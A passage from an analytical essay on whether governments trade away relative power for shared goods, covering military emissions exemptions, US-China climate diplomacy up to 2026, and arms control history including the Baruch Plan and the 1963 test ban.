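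The concern about allies was stronger, because the United States could exempt its own forces at home but couldn't control how Germany or Saudi Arabia would treat fuel burned by visiting American aircraft. Emissions that were a small share of the American total could be a large share of a host's, and industrial hosts would have their own targets to meet. A rule on which country counted which emissions addressed this directly. It didn't require anyone to burn more fuel, and it did little harm to the climate.

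### From exemption to voluntary reporting

Congress wanted more protection than the White House had offered. In May 1998 the House of Representatives passed an amendment prohibiting restrictions on the American armed forces under Kyoto. Its sponsor, the Republican Benjamin Gilman, argued that the treaty would put pressure on future administrations to curtail operations and training (Knight, *Exempts Military from Kyoto Treaty*, IPS news agency, 1998). According to Roll Call's *U.S. Military and Its Carbon Exemption*, the defence bill "double-locked" the exemption won at Kyoto.

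The U.S. armed forces were protected from the Kyoto Protocol, but the treaty never bound the United States, which "disengaged from the Protocol in 2001", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 probably ended the automatic exemption for military emissions. Roll Call reports that the treaty neither exempts these emissions automatically nor requires cuts to them, and The War Horse's *US military has a pollution problem but no accountability* also reports that the exemption ended. *Examining military exceptionalism and its overarching impact* says instead that Paris reaffirmed Kyoto's treatment of militaries, which is less likely because the other two sources agree.

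Governments can still leave their militaries out of their emissions reports, and many publish little. In *FAQs NATO Count them cut them* (2022), the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a research organisation that campaigns for fuller reporting, still described militaries as excused from reporting to the UN climate convention. When the political scientist Neta Crawford looked for a figure for American military emissions for a lecture slide, she found only scattered data, according to Inside Climate News' *The U.S. Military Emits More Carbon Dioxide Into the Atmosphere*. Most of the data excluded overseas operations, although the country had been at war for nearly two decades, and much of the aviation fuel seemed to be missing.

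The best-known global estimate dates from 2022, when CEOBS and Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, put the military share of world emissions at 5.5 per cent. They extrapolated from the few armed forces with usable data, using the number of military personnel in each region, and added emissions from making weapons and other supplies. The Pentagon's 1.4 per cent in the 1990s left out those supply chains, so the two figures are not comparable. The global estimate is rough because China and Russia, which have some of the world's largest armed forces, publish very little about their fuel, and much of the missing data has to be replaced with assumptions.

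Rearmament is probably pushing military emissions up. World military spending rose 41 per cent between 2016 and 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in an August 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. China's rose 62 per cent and Germany's 118 per cent. Emissions need not rise as fast, since some of the money pays for salaries or for more expensive versions of the same weapons. If militaries produce 5.5 per cent of world emissions, as estimated, every 10 per cent rise in their emissions adds about half a per cent to the world total.

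### The "threat multiplier"

American defence officials were thinking about climate change long before Kyoto. In 1956 Roger Revelle, an oceanographer and former naval officer, told a congressional committee that a warmer Arctic could give the Soviet Union an ice-free northern coast and make it a great maritime power. A 1990 Naval War College study examined how changes in seawater would affect sonar. Both treated warming as a help or hindrance to navies, though Revelle also asked for research into how carbon dioxide might change the climate.

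Sherri Goodman, the official who had publicly defended the Pentagon's position on Kyoto ten years earlier, coined the term "threat multiplier" in 2007, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The term describes how climate change makes existing dangers worse, for instance when a drought adds to tensions in an already unstable country. The idea caught on quickly. The Center for Climate and Security (2017) compiled a long list of American military documents on climate change, including the main defence review of 2010 and a 2011 report on the navy. Climate Diplomacy's *Briefing Note No. 3* (2014) reported that the Pentagon's 2014 climate roadmap described effects already visible at military bases.

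The Breakthrough Institute's *The Guns of Warming* criticizes the idea of calling climate change a security threat, which its author helped promote as a consultant. He and his colleagues hoped the idea would bring the one well-funded part of the federal government into the effort to cut emissions. Instead, he argues, the Pentagon used it to ask for more money for things it already wanted. The Pentagon's 2021 climate risk analysis proposed studying how heat reduces the load an aircraft can carry and how storms disrupt supplies, which had been military concerns for decades. The only new priority he found was a plan to eventually include the social cost of greenhouse gases in some decisions.

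The Bulletin article goes further, pointing out that academic research has found no strong or direct causal link between climate change and armed conflict, and arguing that military build-ups themselves worsen climate change. Both critics also want a less ambitious American military for other reasons, and they may expect too much of a defence ministry, which is responsible for protecting a naval base from flooding but not for deciding how a country generates electricity. Their criticism is stronger when officials call a danger existential and then exclude their own main activities from the response.

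In October 2021, Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, called climate change an "existential threat." In December, Biden ordered the federal government to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, but exempted activities related to national security, combat, intelligence and military training. The Breakthrough Institute essay concludes that goals with such an exemption "mean almost nothing at all." This is an exaggeration, but the exemption did matter more than the one at Kyoto because it applied to a federal target rather than a national one. Based on the shares from 1998, operations and training make up roughly two-fifths of the federal government's energy use, but less than 1 per cent of the nation's.

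After President Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration abandoned the military's plans to reduce emissions. Pete Hegseth, his defense secretary, dismissed the issue, saying that the department did training and warfighting, not climate change. Trump's National Security Strategy also made an argument about relative power, claiming that climate and net-zero "ideologies" harm the United States and "subsidize our adversaries". This argument concerns the economy more than military operations.

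Policy on emissions from military operations changed less under Trump than the rhetoric suggests, because Biden had not limited those emissions either. The Bulletin article also reports that some of the Pentagon's work on efficiency and disaster-proofing has continued because it serves military purposes.

### Do greener forces lose anything?

NATO has denied that climate goals conflict with military effectiveness. Its claim that greener armed forces can be as effective as today's, or more so, is partly right.

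The Breakthrough Institute cites an estimate that American forces in Iraq used more than 50 million gallons of fuel a month in 2008. Carrying all of it in 5,000-gallon tanker trucks would have taken more than 10,000 trips a month. Some fuel travelled in other ways, so the real number was lower, but a 10 per cent saving could still have taken hundreds of vulnerable trucks off the roads and freed the soldiers guarding them. A base with its own solar panels and batteries can also keep working when the local grid fails.

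Emissions from aircraft are harder to cut than those from bases, where solar panels can help. Jet fuel made up about 45 per cent of the Pentagon's energy use in 1998. An F-35 fighter burns about 1,300 gallons an hour, enough to drive a hybrid car some 60,000 miles. The War Horse reports that replacing the F-16 with the F-35 was controversial because of the newer plane's fuel consumption. Air forces bought the F-35 for its combat abilities, and its emissions do not seem to have stopped them.

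A more efficient engine lets pilots do the same training with less fuel, and may extend an aircraft's range. Flying fewer hours also saves fuel but reduces readiness. Even efficient engines may not reduce emissions much if commanders use the saved fuel to fly further or more often.

NATO's emissions target does not cover its members' armed forces, according to CEOBS, and members have no obligation to adopt it. By 2022 NATO had not published its method for measuring emissions, so outsiders could not check its progress. Stuart Parkinson of Scientists for Global Responsibility examined the plans of 20 NATO countries and found that Germany and the United Kingdom had greatly reduced their military emissions. But much of the reduction came from cleaner national electricity grids, which lower emissions from barracks without changing how armies fight.

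The Bulletin article argues that significant emissions cuts can only come from smaller armed forces. It may underestimate future fuels and engines, but a smaller force would certainly lose some military strength, and it would lose relative power too unless its rivals also shrank. The Breakthrough essay proposes making emissions part of arms control, with treaties that shrink whole militaries as well as arsenals. Each party would need to see how many aircraft the others were flying and how much fuel they used, information most militaries still don't share.

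## Have governments conceded ground to a rival to get climate action?

As Joe Biden prepared to take office in late 2020, his advisers quarrelled over how to deal with China on climate policy. The United States and China together produced about 45 per cent of the world's emissions, so neither could stop the warming alone. Some of Biden's team feared that John Kerry, the former secretary of state he had chosen as climate envoy, would make concessions to Beijing on other matters to get a deal on emissions.

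### An argument before the inauguration

In December 2020 Thomas Wright, a foreign policy scholar at the Brookings Institution, described the quarrel in *The risk of John Kerry following his own China policy*. He cited three people familiar with Kerry's thinking, who said Kerry saw climate as by far the most important issue between the United States and China. By their account, Kerry still wanted Washington to stand firm where it disagreed with Beijing, but thought geopolitical competition was secondary. Wright reported that almost everyone else on the team rejected concessions and wanted to keep cooperation on one issue separate from disputes on others, an approach called compartmentalisation.

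They feared linkage, which means making cooperation on one issue depend on concessions on another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a climate agreement is worth 10 to Washington and 4 to Beijing. If they negotiate about climate alone, both should sign. But if Beijing knows how badly Washington wants the agreement, it can also demand something else, such as fewer American naval patrols, and Washington will still gain overall as long as it loses less than 10 by conceding. Beijing would partly be bluffing, since it would lose 4 by refusing the agreement. An envoy who has already said that everything else is secondary is badly placed to call the bluff.

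Wright's sources were all anonymous. One, a former Obama administration official, told him that Kerry would deliver leverage to the Chinese "in a wheelbarrow". Officials who criticize a colleague to a writer usually have a motive, and Wright was urging Biden to restrict what Kerry could discuss in Beijing. His essay is good evidence of a dispute but weaker evidence of what Kerry would have traded, because nobody in it describes a concession that Kerry had proposed. Wright thought Kerry might fly to Beijing the day after the inauguration, but Kerry went to Shanghai in April.

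At a White House (2021) press briefing on 27 January, Kerry said he knew some people had been concerned, and promised that issues such as intellectual property theft, market access and the South China Sea would "never be traded for anything that has to do with climate". He called climate a "standalone issue" and said the two governments urgently needed "to compartmentalize".

Wright's sources could still be right despite the promise. Kerry may well have ranked climate first and accepted that he had no authority to make concessions to China for it. He was speaking for an administration whose defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, had just called China "the most significant threat" to the country, as Time reported. The Quincy Institute believed pressure from the foreign policy establishment had forced him to treat competition with China as equally important. As with the Pentagon in 1997, his private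 advice may have differed from his public position.

### The oasis and the desert

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian responded to a question about Kerry's promise. He said China was ready to cooperate on climate change, but that cooperation in particular areas was unlike "flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill". He added that nobody should expect China's support in global affairs while interfering in its domestic affairs (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021).

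Even so, Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, issued a joint statement on climate after meeting in Shanghai that April. The Jamestown Foundation's *Prospects of China-U.S. Climate Diplomacy*, an essay by Kevin Tu, an energy adviser based in Beijing, explains why China went ahead. Chinese leaders considered their country very vulnerable to climate change, and some analysts hoped that climate talks would help improve the wider relationship. Beijing was also hedging. The statement's most substantial clause concerned hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling, and Xi Jinping had already announced it at a video summit with the leaders of France and Germany. Kerry therefore didn't have to make a concession to get that clause.

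China made its largest climate commitment of the period without a matching commitment from the United States. In September 2020, while Donald Trump was still president, Xi announced that China's carbon emissions would peak before 2030 and that the country would be carbon neutral by 2060. Tu estimates that meeting the pledge would eliminate some 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

Kerry returned to China in September 2021, where he met Xie in Tianjin and spoke by video with the foreign minister, Wang Yi. *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), the account published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports Wang saying that the Americans want climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by deserts will sooner or later turn to desert. Wang asked Washington to stop treating China as a threat and to respond to the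 "two lists" and "three bottom lines", demands that China had already put to the Americans. Kerry told reporters he had replied that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", according to the Reuters story *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*.

The journalist Shi Jiangtao wrote in *Climate crisis*, a South China Morning Post column, that this left Kerry in an almost impossible position. China wanted a grand bargain, but the Biden administration refused to trade concessions for climate progress. Two months after the warning, though, the two governments issued another joint declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, so Beijing had not yet enforced the link it had asserted between climate and other issues.

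### The suspension of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and had warned against the trip. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), which China published on 5 August, listed eight responses. China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation on illegal migrants, legal assistance, transnational crime and drugs. The last item on the list suspended climate talks.

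Kerry said that China's suspension of climate talks "punishes the world, particularly the developing world", China Daily reported. A Chinese embassy spokesperson replied that the United States could not represent the whole world, and that China would keep working on climate change through international bodies. Xie, China's climate envoy, called the Americans "fully responsible", according to Caixin's *China’s Climate Envoy Blames U.S. for Beijing’s Decision to Halt Climate Talks* (2022).

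The embassy's distinction matters because Beijing stopped talking to one country but kept its emissions targets and stayed in the UN negotiations. It could therefore show anger over Taiwan while giving up fairly little, particularly if Chinese officials thought Washington wanted the talks more than they did. But John Podesta, a former climate adviser to President Obama, told E&E News that the coming UN negotiations would be "all that much more difficult" without serious dialogue between the two largest emitters.

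The episode also exposed a weakness in the American approach that Kerry could do little about. Pelosi was not part of the administration, and an envoy who promises to leave Taiwan out of climate negotiations cannot promise how Congress will act on Taiwan. His Chinese counterpart is free to link the two issues.

Some contact probably continued in private. In comments republished by Tsinghua University, Yvo de Boer, a former head of the UN climate secretariat, said that Kerry and Xie's close personal relationship had kept an informal dialogue going. He didn't say what they discussed.

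### What came back, and what lapsed

Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but relations were disrupted again in early 2023 when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over its territory. Kerry spent four days in Beijing in July 2023, and the United States Institute of Peace reported no major breakthrough. During the visit, Xi told a conference in China that the country would decarbonise on its own timeline. In *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*, the Washington think tank CSIS took the vagueness of the State Department's statement as a sign of how hard it had become to keep climate talks separate from other disputes.

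The agreement came in November at Sunnylands, an estate in California. *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) set up a working group on energy, methane and other matters. Both countries would aim to advance at least five large carbon capture projects each by 2030. They supported a global goal of tripling renewable energy capacity, and said their climate targets for 2035 would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases.

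The clause on all greenhouse gases was new for China, as was one in which both governments expected "post-peaking meaningful absolute power sector emission reduction" during the 2020s. The second clause meant that Beijing was willing to discuss emissions from power stations falling before 2030, although it had formally promised only that national emissions would stop rising by then. Li Shuo, in *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, written for the Asia Society, counted both clauses as notable progress. But he pointed out that neither side had made a groundbreaking commitment at home, unlike in the joint statements of the Obama years, and that independent analysts already expected China's emissions to peak early. If they were right, the second clause added little to what China was already going to do.

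Li also describes the statement as part of a broader effort to stabilise relations before Biden and Xi met the next day. Talks had stopped when relations worsened and resumed when both governments wanted to improve them, roughly as Zhao and Wang had told the Americans to expect.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and sent no delegation to COP31, the UN climate conference in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. The conference ended without an overall agreement after the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). China's environment minister had been too optimistic in June, when AsiaOne's *Climate fight will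 not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026) reported the minister telling other governments that the process would not "even slow down" because some countries were absent. Rivalry between Washington and Beijing was not the immediate cause of the failure, though American pressure on other governments might have affected the outcome in either direction.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed that China would buy 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. That is about 2 per cent of China's annual coal imports, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026). A China specialist at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air told Carbon Brief that Xi had not raised climate, and took this to mean that Beijing was looking for partners elsewhere. In November the two presidents joined Vladimir Putin in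 a declaration on producing more refined oil products.

The Polish broadcaster RMF24, in *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), lists the topics Trump and Xi discussed that month, including drug smuggling, fraud, the deportation of illegal migrants and keeping AI under human control. Beijing had suspended cooperation on migrants, drugs, crime and climate in 2022, and of these only climate had not returned to the agenda. Chinese leaders still called climate a priority elsewhere, so it was probably absent because the American government no longer wanted to discuss it.

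### Would putting climate first have worked better?

In the Quincy Institute's 2021 brief, Anatol Lieven called the attempt to keep climate separate from a hostile relationship "quixotic". He noted that the Cold War had ruled out US-Soviet cooperation in almost every field except, belatedly, nuclear arms control. He wanted Washington to design its whole China strategy so that tensions did not obstruct climate action.

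Lieven made the proposal more concrete in Responsible Statecraft's *Kerry's China climate talks should focus on coal consumption*, arguing that Washington should reduce military tensions with Beijing and promote "mutual compromise in maritime disputes" around China. This would be a real concession of relative power, since the two militaries compete over the American position in those waters. Lieven thought Washington would give up little, because the disputed sandbanks in the South China Sea will be under water anyway if the seas rise far enough.

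Lieven also argued that the two issues are physically connected, because China can either import liquefied natural gas by sea or burn its own coal, which emits much more carbon dioxide. The more its leaders fear that the US Navy might blockade the gas, the more they will rely on coal. Tu's account of Chinese planning supports part of this. Beijing raised the priority of energy security in its 2021 five-year plan in case relations stayed bad, and this helped coal. But it also helped renewables, which don't need imported fuel. A calmer South China Sea would therefore have a less certain net effect on emissions than Lieven suggests.

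*Biden's Climate Dilemma*, a reply to Wright in The Diplomat, is sympathetic to Lieven's ranking, since Chinese control of the South China Sea would probably not threaten America's existence and a failure to stop climate change would. But it argues that India and other industrialising countries would also have to cut emissions, so even a complete understanding between Washington and Beijing might not deliver the benefit that the concession was supposed to secure.

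Wright objected that China could take the concession and ignore its side of the deal. The United States could do the same, and its record was worse. Lieven asked why other states should make serious concessions when a new president could cancel what the last one had agreed. A naval withdrawal and a promise about coal plants in 2035 would also be carried out at different times, so whichever state acted first would have to trust the other for a decade. China had little reason to trust the United States after its two withdrawals from climate treaties.

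### Can rivalry cut emissions instead?

Gabriel Collins of Rice University's Baker Institute and Andrew Erickson of the U.S. Naval War College drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same distrust. In *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen*, they warned that Washington might give up vital interests at the start of negotiations and get nothing in return, or make costly emissions cuts while China failed to do its part. They wanted the United States to compete first, by leading a coalition of allies that taxed carbon at home and charged for it at the border. They expected that China would then seek terms with the coalition to protect its exports, and would make more credible promises than Washington could get by asking. They left room for talks if Beijing took part in good faith.

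A carbon border charge makes importers pay for the emissions from making their goods. A charge of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide would add $100 to a tonne of steel that released two tonnes of the gas in production, but only $20 to steel that released 0.4 tonnes. A Chinese steelmaker could avoid most of the charge by cutting its plant's emissions. Lieven accepted that the United States might have to threaten tariffs linked to emissions, provided that it acted with the European Union, did not exempt friendly countries and met the same standards itself.

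There is some evidence that pressure of this sort can influence Beijing. Tu interprets the 2020 pledge of carbon neutrality as a defensive attempt to head off pressure from a strengthened alliance between Europe and the United States. If he is right, the prospect of a coalition contributed to the largest climate promise any government had made. But he also thinks that Beijing set undemanding early targets, and that it courted France and Germany to keep such an alliance from forming.

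Nobody has properly tested the rest of the plan. The European Union has introduced a carbon border charge, but the United States has no national carbon tax and has left the Paris Agreement, so it is in no position to lead the coalition Collins and Erickson proposed.

Industrial competition has gone much further. USIP describes China's investment in renewable energy as primarily an industrial policy, meant to make the country a leading player. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency now expects China's energy emissions to peak before 2030 and to fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, the largest absolute decline of any region. The agency also expects wind and solar output to grow more than twice as much between 2025 and 2035 as in the previous decade. China's electric vehicle exports in August 2026 were 33 per cent higher than a year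 earlier.

Collins and Erickson were right that China would respond to its commercial interests, and right to stress its attachment to coal. China burned 19 per cent more coal in 2020 than in 2010, even though coal's share of its electricity fell from about 70 per cent to 57 per cent. They expected outsiders to change China's behaviour by threatening its model of growth, but clean technology largely became part of that model without that threat. Because the Chinese government profits from selling electric cars, it needs less persuading that the world should stop burning petrol.

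Rival governments cause a problem when they respond with ordinary tariffs, which work very differently from a carbon charge. If an imported electric car costs $20,000 and a domestic petrol car costs $25,000, a 50 per cent tariff raises the price of the electric car to $30,000, and some buyers choose petrol. European governments have been moving in this direction. By September 2026 the EU had asked Beijing to limit its exports of hybrid cars and Britain to raise its tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles. The German car industry had also said for the first time that it would consider tariffs on Chinese hybrids.

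The United States did something similar with solar power. Inside Climate News' *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China* notes that Congress barred imports of solar panels and components linked to forced labour in China. The moral case for the law was strong, but it restricted access to the largest supplier of panels. At the January 2021 briefing where Kerry made his promise, Gina McCarthy, who ran Biden's domestic climate policy, said that clean energy had to be "manufactured in the United States of America". Global Times' *China, US climate envoys meet in Davos amid tensions* criticised Washington for talking about limiting China's advantage in solar energy while promoting climate cooperation, and quoted a researcher who called this "two-faced".

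Tariffs may still help in the long run. A second large manufacturing base could eventually lower prices, and would protect importers if China cut off supplies. Wright thought senators might vote for climate measures framed as competition with China that they would reject if framed as cooperation. The Quincy Institute feared that such framing would strengthen the habit of seeing everything as a military contest. The balance of these effects depends on how long the new factories take to match Chinese costs. Until they do, higher prices slow the switch from fossil fuels.

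### Did either side give anything up?

There is no public record of the United States conceding military, economic or technological strength to China in return for climate action, or of China making such a concession to the United States. Kerry ruled out such a trade, and Shi's column suggests that the refusal was genuine. China's pledges are better described as investments in an industry it hoped to dominate, so they probably added to its relative power.

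In the trades that can be documented, governments were willing to give up a little climate action for other goals, rather than concede ground to get it. Beijing gave up climate talks to defend its claim to Taiwan. Congress accepted more expensive solar power to act against forced labour, and several governments accepted more expensive electric cars to protect their manufacturers. Only the Taiwan case was about security in the usual sense.

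The Biden administration's internal papers are not yet public, so outsiders could easily have missed a quiet concession, such as a delayed export control or a cancelled naval patrol. Even if one comes to light, it will be difficult to show that officials made it for the sake of the climate, because the administration had many other reasons to want calmer relations with Beijing in 2023.

Keeping climate separate worked as long as both governments wanted it to. It produced three joint statements in less than three years, with no known concessions on other issues, and the talks recovered from a serious crisis over Taiwan. But the statements required little of either government, and Beijing could stop the talks whenever it chose. The policy also did nothing to protect climate cooperation from American voters. Kerry had predicted at the same White House briefing that markets would move so far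 in four years that no politician could undo the change, and he may have been right about China's factories.

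## Have states given up weapons to reduce the risk of catastrophe?

The United States and China gave up no known military strength by signing their climate statements. Arms control treaties limit weapons, so they are a better place to look for states that knowingly gave up relative power. To judge each case, it helps to know how much military value the state gave up, who inside its national security establishment objected, what the objectors got in return, and whether anyone could check that other states were complying.

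### International control of the bomb

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, although it had fewer than a dozen. That March it published a plan for giving them up. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, led the panel that wrote most of it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. Countries could still do harmless work, such as medical research, under licence.

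The panel chose international ownership because it distrusted inspection. A national reactor can serve a civilian purpose one year and make bomb material the next, so inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. If only the authority could run such plants, finding a national one would prove a violation.

President Truman picked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes these words at the start of its argument for protecting humanity rather than individual states. Baruch had added the conditions that violators would face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would dispose of its bombs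 only once the whole system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first outlaw atomic bombs, then destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

Each government wanted its rival to take the first risk. Baruch's timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy theirs before anyone could find out what Soviet scientists were building. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites research concluding that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

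The American military had doubts as well. Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, advised Baruch that the American bomb deterred aggression, and that the country should not limit its ability to make or use the bomb until a reliable inspection system existed. In July, while the talks were under way, the armed forces exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on ships.

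In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Scholars still dispute whether any version of the plan could have succeeded. The United States had offered to give up the most valuable weapon in the world, but only if the Soviet Union first accepted a system that the Americans had designed. The offer is therefore weak evidence that the United States would have done so.

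### Fallout and the failed comprehensive ban

By the mid-1950s nuclear weapons endangered people through testing as well as through the risk of war. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 the American Bravo test in the Pacific exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 8. It contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

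Officials in the Eisenhower administration disagreed about whether to stop nuclear testing. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe offered Eisenhower a third view in March 1958. It expected the country to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of that year, so a test ban would benefit American relative power by preserving that lead.

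The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban on all tests. They spent most of the next four years arguing about underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. American officials at first wanted to inspect 20 sites a year on Soviet territory, about one for every five unexplained tremors they expected. By early 1963 they were asking for seven and Kennedy was willing to consider five, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

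The remaining gap was small. If inspectors had chosen at random among 100 tremors a year, five visits would have had a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten secret tests, and three visits a 27 per cent chance. Part of the American demand also rested on an Air Force office's estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which was far too high. The office's work was so secret that the error took years to emerge.

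Moscow saw the inspections as a military risk. Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His government had called for an end to testing for several years, which suggests that it objected more to inspections than to a ban. But the Soviet military, too, wanted to test, and it pressured Khrushchev into breaking the moratorium in September 1961. The two superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in two years.

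### What the Joint Chiefs wanted in return

In the summer of 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect most of these tests from abroad, so the ban did not require inspectors. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July.

In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), dated the next day, the heads of the American armed services gave the secretary of defense their opinion of such a treaty. They listed six criteria for accepting it. The first was that giving up these tests must not significantly harm America's "relative military strength" against the Soviet Union. The second was that any progress the Soviets might make by cheating must not significantly harm it either. The Chiefs saw reasonable doubt that the treaty would meet either criterion.

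The Chiefs objected that a ban would stop the United States from testing weapons of 10 to 100 megatons, studying how the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion affected missile silos, and proving that its warheads could get through Soviet defences. They thought the Soviets probably already knew more than the Americans in several of these fields, so an equal ban would hurt the United States more. The CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (30 July 1963) partly supports them. According to the agency, the Soviet Union appeared to be ahead in weapons of very high yield and about level between 2 and 10 megatons. The Chiefs also believed that the Soviets could occasionally explode a bomb of up to 20 kilotons high above remote parts of the southern hemisphere with little risk that anyone could prove it.

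The Chiefs concluded that the treaty would be "militarily disadvantageous" and that only overriding non-military considerations could put it in the national interest. Their memorandum comes closer than anything in the Pentagon's Kyoto papers to weighing a shared good against a rival's strength. It still left the decision to the politicians, and the Chiefs conceded that the partial ban was less risky than the comprehensive one they had opposed. In another memorandum to the same secretary, they had called the comprehensive draft a "loophole" for secret Soviet tests.

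By 12 August they had changed their position. The Office of the Historian's *August 1963* lists a statement in which the Chiefs noted their concerns but supported ratification. In return they wanted four commitments, known as the Safeguards, which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reproduces:

- an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests;
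- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The first and third had already appeared among the July criteria, and Washington could meet them by spending money. The criterion about relative strength was harder to meet, because the Chiefs thought the Soviets had already carried out the most important atmospheric tests.

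Personal influence also contributed to the change. Walter Poole writes in the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1961–1964 that civilian leaders saw the service chiefs' support for the treaty as one of Maxwell Taylor's main achievements as chairman. Kennedy had personally chosen Taylor, and the service chiefs tended to see him as the civilians' representative among them. It is therefore hard to tell how far the Safeguards persuaded the Chiefs and how far they gave the Chiefs a dignified way to yield.

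The concessions were real. Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter of 10 September, and two weeks later the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A hearing record published by the U.S. Congress includes a 24 October letter from the Atomic Energy Commission about additional money for the weapons programme that year.

### How much did the test ban cost?

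Giving up atmospheric tests did less military harm than the Chiefs had feared. In 1971 Carl Walske, who advised the secretary of defense on atomic energy, said the tests carried out since 1963 had made possible two new missiles, Poseidon and Minuteman III, which would otherwise have been at best a fraction as effective. Walske had reason to praise a programme he helped to oversee, but later governments acted as if he was right. In 1976 President Ford relaxed the requirement to be ready for atmospheric tests, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on that readiness.

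Many American politicians had also thought the country could bear the risk. According to a speech in the Senate debate, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), all but one of the committee's witnesses believed the United States was superior in nuclear weapons. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reports that before the talks in Moscow, 34 senators had proposed that the United States offer a partial ban and, if the offer failed, stop atmospheric and underwater tests unilaterally.

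Kennedy wanted the test ban treaty to slow the spread of nuclear weapons as well as reduce fallout. He told reporters in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his advisers were especially worried about China. They hoped a treaty with Moscow would isolate Beijing, and Kennedy told his negotiator to sound out the Soviets about joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons is a shared good, but it also protects the relative power of the countries that already have them.

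China and France refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France held about 50 in the South Pacific. Both countries benefited from the superpowers' restraint while adding fallout of their own. The Pentagon monitored French tests under a programme called NICE DOG, partly to learn about the effects of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in the tests, which the treaty forbade, but Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, overruled them.

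Kennedy accepted a test ban treaty that his military advisers called disadvantageous, before anyone knew how much could be learned from underground testing. He could plausibly argue that the alternative was worse, and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, thought the country would face greater risks without a test ban than with one. The episode is the best-documented case of such a trade-off, though Kennedy knowingly accepted only an uncertain disadvantage in a few fields, and he made concessions to his generals to get them to accept it.

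### Biological weapons

Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. Its arsenal then included two agents meant to kill people, three meant to incapacitate them and two meant to kill crops. Military doctrine treated the lethal weapons as a deterrent, for use only in response to a biological attack.

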